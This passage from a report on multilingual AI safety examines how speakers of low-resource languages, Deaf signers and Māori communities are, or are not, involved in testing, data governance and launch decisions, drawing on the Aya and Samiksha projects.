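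Eleven months after the report of celebrations, Dalton-Reedy interviewed Deaf leaders who were much more worried (*Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language*, 2026). Rāhera Turner, who chairs a Māori Deaf advisory group, had seen AI-generated signing that looked unnatural and said that people were making up signs. Catherine Greenwood, who chairs the New Zealand Sign Language Board, feared for Deaf people who teach the language for a living. The Board accepts that AI could improve access, but says that human expertise must stay central in health care and justice. It adds that signing in public is not consent for companies to train AI on a person's language, image or movements.

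These positions can be reconciled, since someone can welcome an avatar that announces a platform change and still want a human interpreter in court. Slides from a 2026 conference of ACE Aotearoa, an adult education body, make this distinction, accepting avatars for transport, hotels and notifications and calling for monitoring led by Deaf people. Emergencies are harder to classify, because a wrong sign in an evacuation message could kill someone, but the alternative may be no message in sign language at all.

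The British Deaf Association complains in a discussion paper that others have named Deaf signers as beneficiaries of AI with "little effective engagement across the field". It asks for meaningful involvement and doesn't reject the technology outright.

### What researchers and advocates ask for

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) reports the takeaways from a meeting on multilingual AI that four public-interest research and advocacy groups held at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Because these groups organised the meeting, the paper shows what informed critics want, but not how common those wishes are among speakers of the affected languages.

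They want people outside the companies to run tests. Some developers already give researchers access, but the developer picks the researchers, and outsiders who test a model without permission may face legal threats. The group therefore wants companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. It also wants companies to publish detailed results regularly, even if they choose which problems to fix, and to tell the communities they consulted what changed and by how much. For example, if midwives in Kano spent a week finding faults in the Hausa assistant, the developer should tell them which faults it had fixed. Community groups distrust technology companies partly because the companies rarely contact them and don't follow up when they do.

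The group also warns that translated health tests can miss local concerns, such as the questions Indian patients ask about tuberculosis, which is much rarer in most Western countries.

In *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, Olofsson (2026), a UN official writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies mistake having a language in the training data for including the people who speak it. A company could double its Hausa data and still let no Hausa speakers decide how to label it, what counts as working, or where to use the model. Olofsson wants communities to have decision-making authority over language data, "not just consultation", and wants regulators to treat reliability in each relevant language as a safety requirement.

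The distinction between data and control is useful, and Te Hiku's response to Whisper shows why. But Olofsson overstates the lack of regulation by claiming that no major jurisdiction could stop a high-risk system that works reliably in only one language. The American rule on language access in health care already requires accurate help for patients. The essay also gives little detail on how a community would reach a decision.

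Masakhane, a network of over 2,000 researchers working on African languages, is among the models Olofsson recommends following. Olofsson says its principles are that communities should decide which data represents them, keep ownership of it and determine how others use it. Researchers who speak a language can spot faults that outsiders miss, but they aren't typical speakers, and some need the data for their own work.

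Other African researchers object mainly to neglect. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Korir writes from an AI lab in Nairobi that almost nobody has tested models for safety in the smaller languages of Africa, Asia and South America. He wants communities to help create safety data and influence what researchers study. Tukaki (2026) reported in *Who Owns the Future?* that the Māori technology leader Dan Te Whenua Walker likewise wants Indigenous people to shape AI, not just consume it.

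There is some evidence that local judgement changes which answers count as harmful. Banerjee and colleagues describe tests of small and medium-sized models across 11 cultures, on subjects such as religion, migration and corruption. Models that looked safe on standard measures of toxic language still gave answers that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful. Training the models on local people's preferences substantially reduced such answers without making the models less informative.

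### The UN Development Programme's phases

Song and colleagues, in their article for the UN Development Programme and the Korea AI Safety Institute, propose building a model's support for a language in phases. The model must first recognise the script and understand the language. It must then follow instructions, reason about context and deal with uncertainty. Full safety training and monitoring come last. This order makes sense because a refusal is little evidence of safety if the model barely understands the question, as with the small Qwen model's refusals in broken Hausa.

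This order is also risky, because a model that has learned to follow instructions in Hausa but hasn't yet had safety training in it could be more harmful than one that doesn't understand the language. The phases would protect users only if the developer held back risky functions until the last phase. Song and colleagues don't say which phase a language must reach before launch.

Speakers are more specific about control of the data. The UN Development Programme runs projects called Local Language Accelerators in countries including Mexico, Namibia and Serbia. In these projects, local language communities and other "key stakeholders" decide who owns the data and how to share the data and any revenue. This gives speakers more power than a survey does, although the outcome depends on who those stakeholders are.

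### How speakers took part in Aya and Samiksha

Cohere's research lab recruited about 3,000 collaborators in 119 countries for Aya, its project to build models that work in many languages. Peppin and colleagues, who worked at Cohere, report that volunteers of any academic or professional background could lead the work on their language as "Language Ambassadors". Contributors wrote or edited more than 200,000 examples in 65 languages. Almost half of the collection website's users were on phones, so a tool designed only for computers would have shut many of them out.

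Participation depended heavily on local conditions. Burmese began with 35 volunteers, who withdrew when civil war broke out. The ambassador for Armenian also left because of a conflict. Power cuts ended some volunteers' video calls early, and the organisers couldn't deliver thank-you gifts to contributors in Somalia, Yemen and Palestine. In many languages a few people wrote most of the examples, so French data, for example, might reflect France but miss Quebec and Senegal.

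The full Aya collection contained 513 million prompts and answers, so the human examples made up about 0.04% of it. Templates and machine translation supplied nearly everything else. Peppin and colleagues argue that the added volume helped rare languages more than the lower quality hurt them. For safety testing, the lab paid native speakers of eight languages, not including Hausa, to write harmful prompts and mark whether each was harmful everywhere or only in a particular culture.

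Speakers had a larger role in deciding what to test in Samiksha, a set of tests for Indian languages. Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an organisation that pays people for language data work, ran a pilot on health questions in mid-2025. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail.

The researchers interviewed representatives of five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. They used the interviews to draw up a list of topics, such as pregnancy, tuberculosis and care of older relatives. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions based on their own lives and concerns. One example on the topic list came from someone who couldn't speak freely to her gynaecologist, who told her mother everything. Twenty-three native speakers rated three models'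 answers for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness, and recorded their reasons.

| | Aya | Samiksha pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 3,000 collaborators | Five organisations and about 26 data workers |
| Languages | 65 with human-written data | 3 |
| Main task | Writing training examples | Choosing topics, writing test questions and rating answers |
| Payment | Volunteers, with paid safety testers | Data workers paid, organisations unpaid |

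Karya paid 10 rupees per question, or about 8,100 rupees (roughly $100) for all 810. Training and coordination cost extra, but a developer should still be able to afford questions written by speakers. The health organisations were unpaid, and most could spare only a few hours. The researchers plan to pay them in later rounds.

The organisations disagreed about what makes a good answer. One favoured a reassuring and perhaps slightly optimistic reply that directs the person to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. They agreed that chatbots should handle dialects, involve experts and refer people to care when necessary. They also said that women may find it easier to ask a chatbot than a relative about sensitive subjects. If a feature is withheld, asking a family member is not an adequate substitute for those women.

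The raters' scores correlated poorly with those of the two LLM judges, at about 0.13 for each judge, compared with about 0.40 between the judges themselves. People marked answers down for missing information and subtle mistakes that the judges tended to overlook. But the raters said they found accuracy hard to assess, and the pilot had no separate score for safety, so a clear and kind answer with the wrong dose could have scored well. The questions were also less urgent than those people ask in real trouble. The researchers therefore recommend separate expert ratings for accuracy and safety, along with questions from real chatbot logs.

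Samiksha has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, with over 100,000 human evaluations, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. Experts and local organisations now check a sample of the community's ratings.

Bhatia and colleagues describe Samiksha as a test created with ASHA workers, India's community health workers. In the pilot, the researchers learned about these workers mainly from the five organisations, which said that ASHA workers tend to prefer short answers while patients like longer, more reassuring ones. The organisations stressed that their observations were no substitute for asking users. For *ASHABot* (2024), a study of a chatbot built for the same workforce, researchers did interview health workers directly.

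In both the Aya and Samiksha projects, speakers mostly influenced data and tests. Cohere decided to release Aya, and the Samiksha raters could give a model a bad score but couldn't block its launch.

### Who may speak for a language

The organisations that speak up have different mandates. Te Hiku answers to the five tribes that own it, which gives it a strong claim to decide about their recordings and a weaker one to decide for every Māori speaker. The British Deaf Association is a membership organisation, Masakhane is made up of researchers, and Samiksha's partners serve patients. The New Zealand government's *Māori data and AI guidance for business*, published on data.govt.nz, says governance or advisory groups can help businesses ensure they have "the right authority" to use Māori data. The guidance lets each business choose the group, so a business could choose one likely to agree.

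Nobody has a comparable claim to speak for more than 100 million Hausa speakers in several countries. The Nigerian government can regulate a product in Nigeria, but it has no authority over Hausa speakers in Niger or Hamburg. Most launch decisions, however, affect only some of a language's speakers. A developer deciding whether to launch a maternity service in Kano needs to hear from women who would use it, midwives, and the clinics that would treat anyone it harmed, but doesn't need someone to represent all Hausa speakers.

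### Setting a threshold or blocking a launch

Such a group could set part of a safety threshold. Testers can estimate how often the assistant gives dangerous answers, but they have no special authority to decide how many useful answers are worth losing to avoid a dangerous one. In Case B of the earlier worked example, withholding the assistant meant losing about 60 safe answers for each unsafe one avoided. Mothers and midwives could discuss whether that is acceptable for questions about clinic hours, fever and bleeding, and set a different limit for each. The developer would publish the limits before testing so it couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

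Local people shouldn't be able to lower every threshold, though. They can accept a risk to themselves, but not on behalf of people elsewhere who could be hurt by misuse. A majority might also accept a danger that falls mainly on a minority. Burmese speakers might well have voted to keep Facebook in 2017, while the Rohingya, most of whom have a different first language, faced the worst of the violence. A threshold for hate speech in Burmese therefore has to protect people who don't speak Burmese.

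A veto over data works very differently from a veto over a launch. Under the Māori data sovereignty principles, reproduced in the Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, Māori have an inherent right to control Māori data, including its use and reuse. A group with its own archive can enforce this right by refusing to share the archive. But a model can still learn the language from the web, and the refusal may leave the developer without good material for safety training. Speakers could then get a model that uses their language but is less safe in it. As a compromise, the group could license recordings or questions for testing only and forbid the company to train on them.

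A veto over a launch needs a law, a contract or a developer's promise. A hospital or health ministry can refuse to offer a service, and a developer can agree not to list a language as supported until a local panel approves. None of them can recall a model that people have already downloaded. An indefinite veto would have the same drawbacks as indefinite withholding by a company. A panel that refuses could be required to give reasons and reconsider after the next test.

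The best way to handle disagreement depends on who bears the harm. If some women in Kano distrust the assistant and others want it, those who distrust it can decline to use it, provided the clinic keeps a human alternative. Personal choice doesn't settle Taiuru's objection, because he thinks the technology harms something all Māori share, which he can't avoid by leaving it off his own phone. Nor does it settle Turner's complaint about invented signs, which could spread to people who never watch an avatar. A community has to decide together about harms like these, and a company that goes ahead should at least publish the objections along with the approval.

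### People nobody asked

None of these surveys, interviews or meetings asked a representative group of speakers to choose between releasing a less safe feature, withholding it and labelling it. The German survey came closest to measuring demand, but most of its respondents could switch to a well-tested language. Samiksha's 15 question writers were aged 19 to 36, used chatbots regularly and, with one exception, had been to university. They could say little about what a 60-year-old who can't read would want from a voice assistant.

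The people nobody asked include those who speak only a low-resource language, those without internet access, and those who received a harmful answer or a pointless refusal. They also include third parties, such as the targets of hateful posts that a chatbot might help write. Children can't give meaningful consent, and their interests may differ from their parents' wish for a quick answer.

The organisers of PROMPTS in Kano could ask some of these questions when mothers enrol. They could read them aloud in Hausa, describe the risk as a number of women out of 1,000, and ask what each woman would do without the service. They would also need to ask women who decline to enrol, because a survey of users would miss their reasons.
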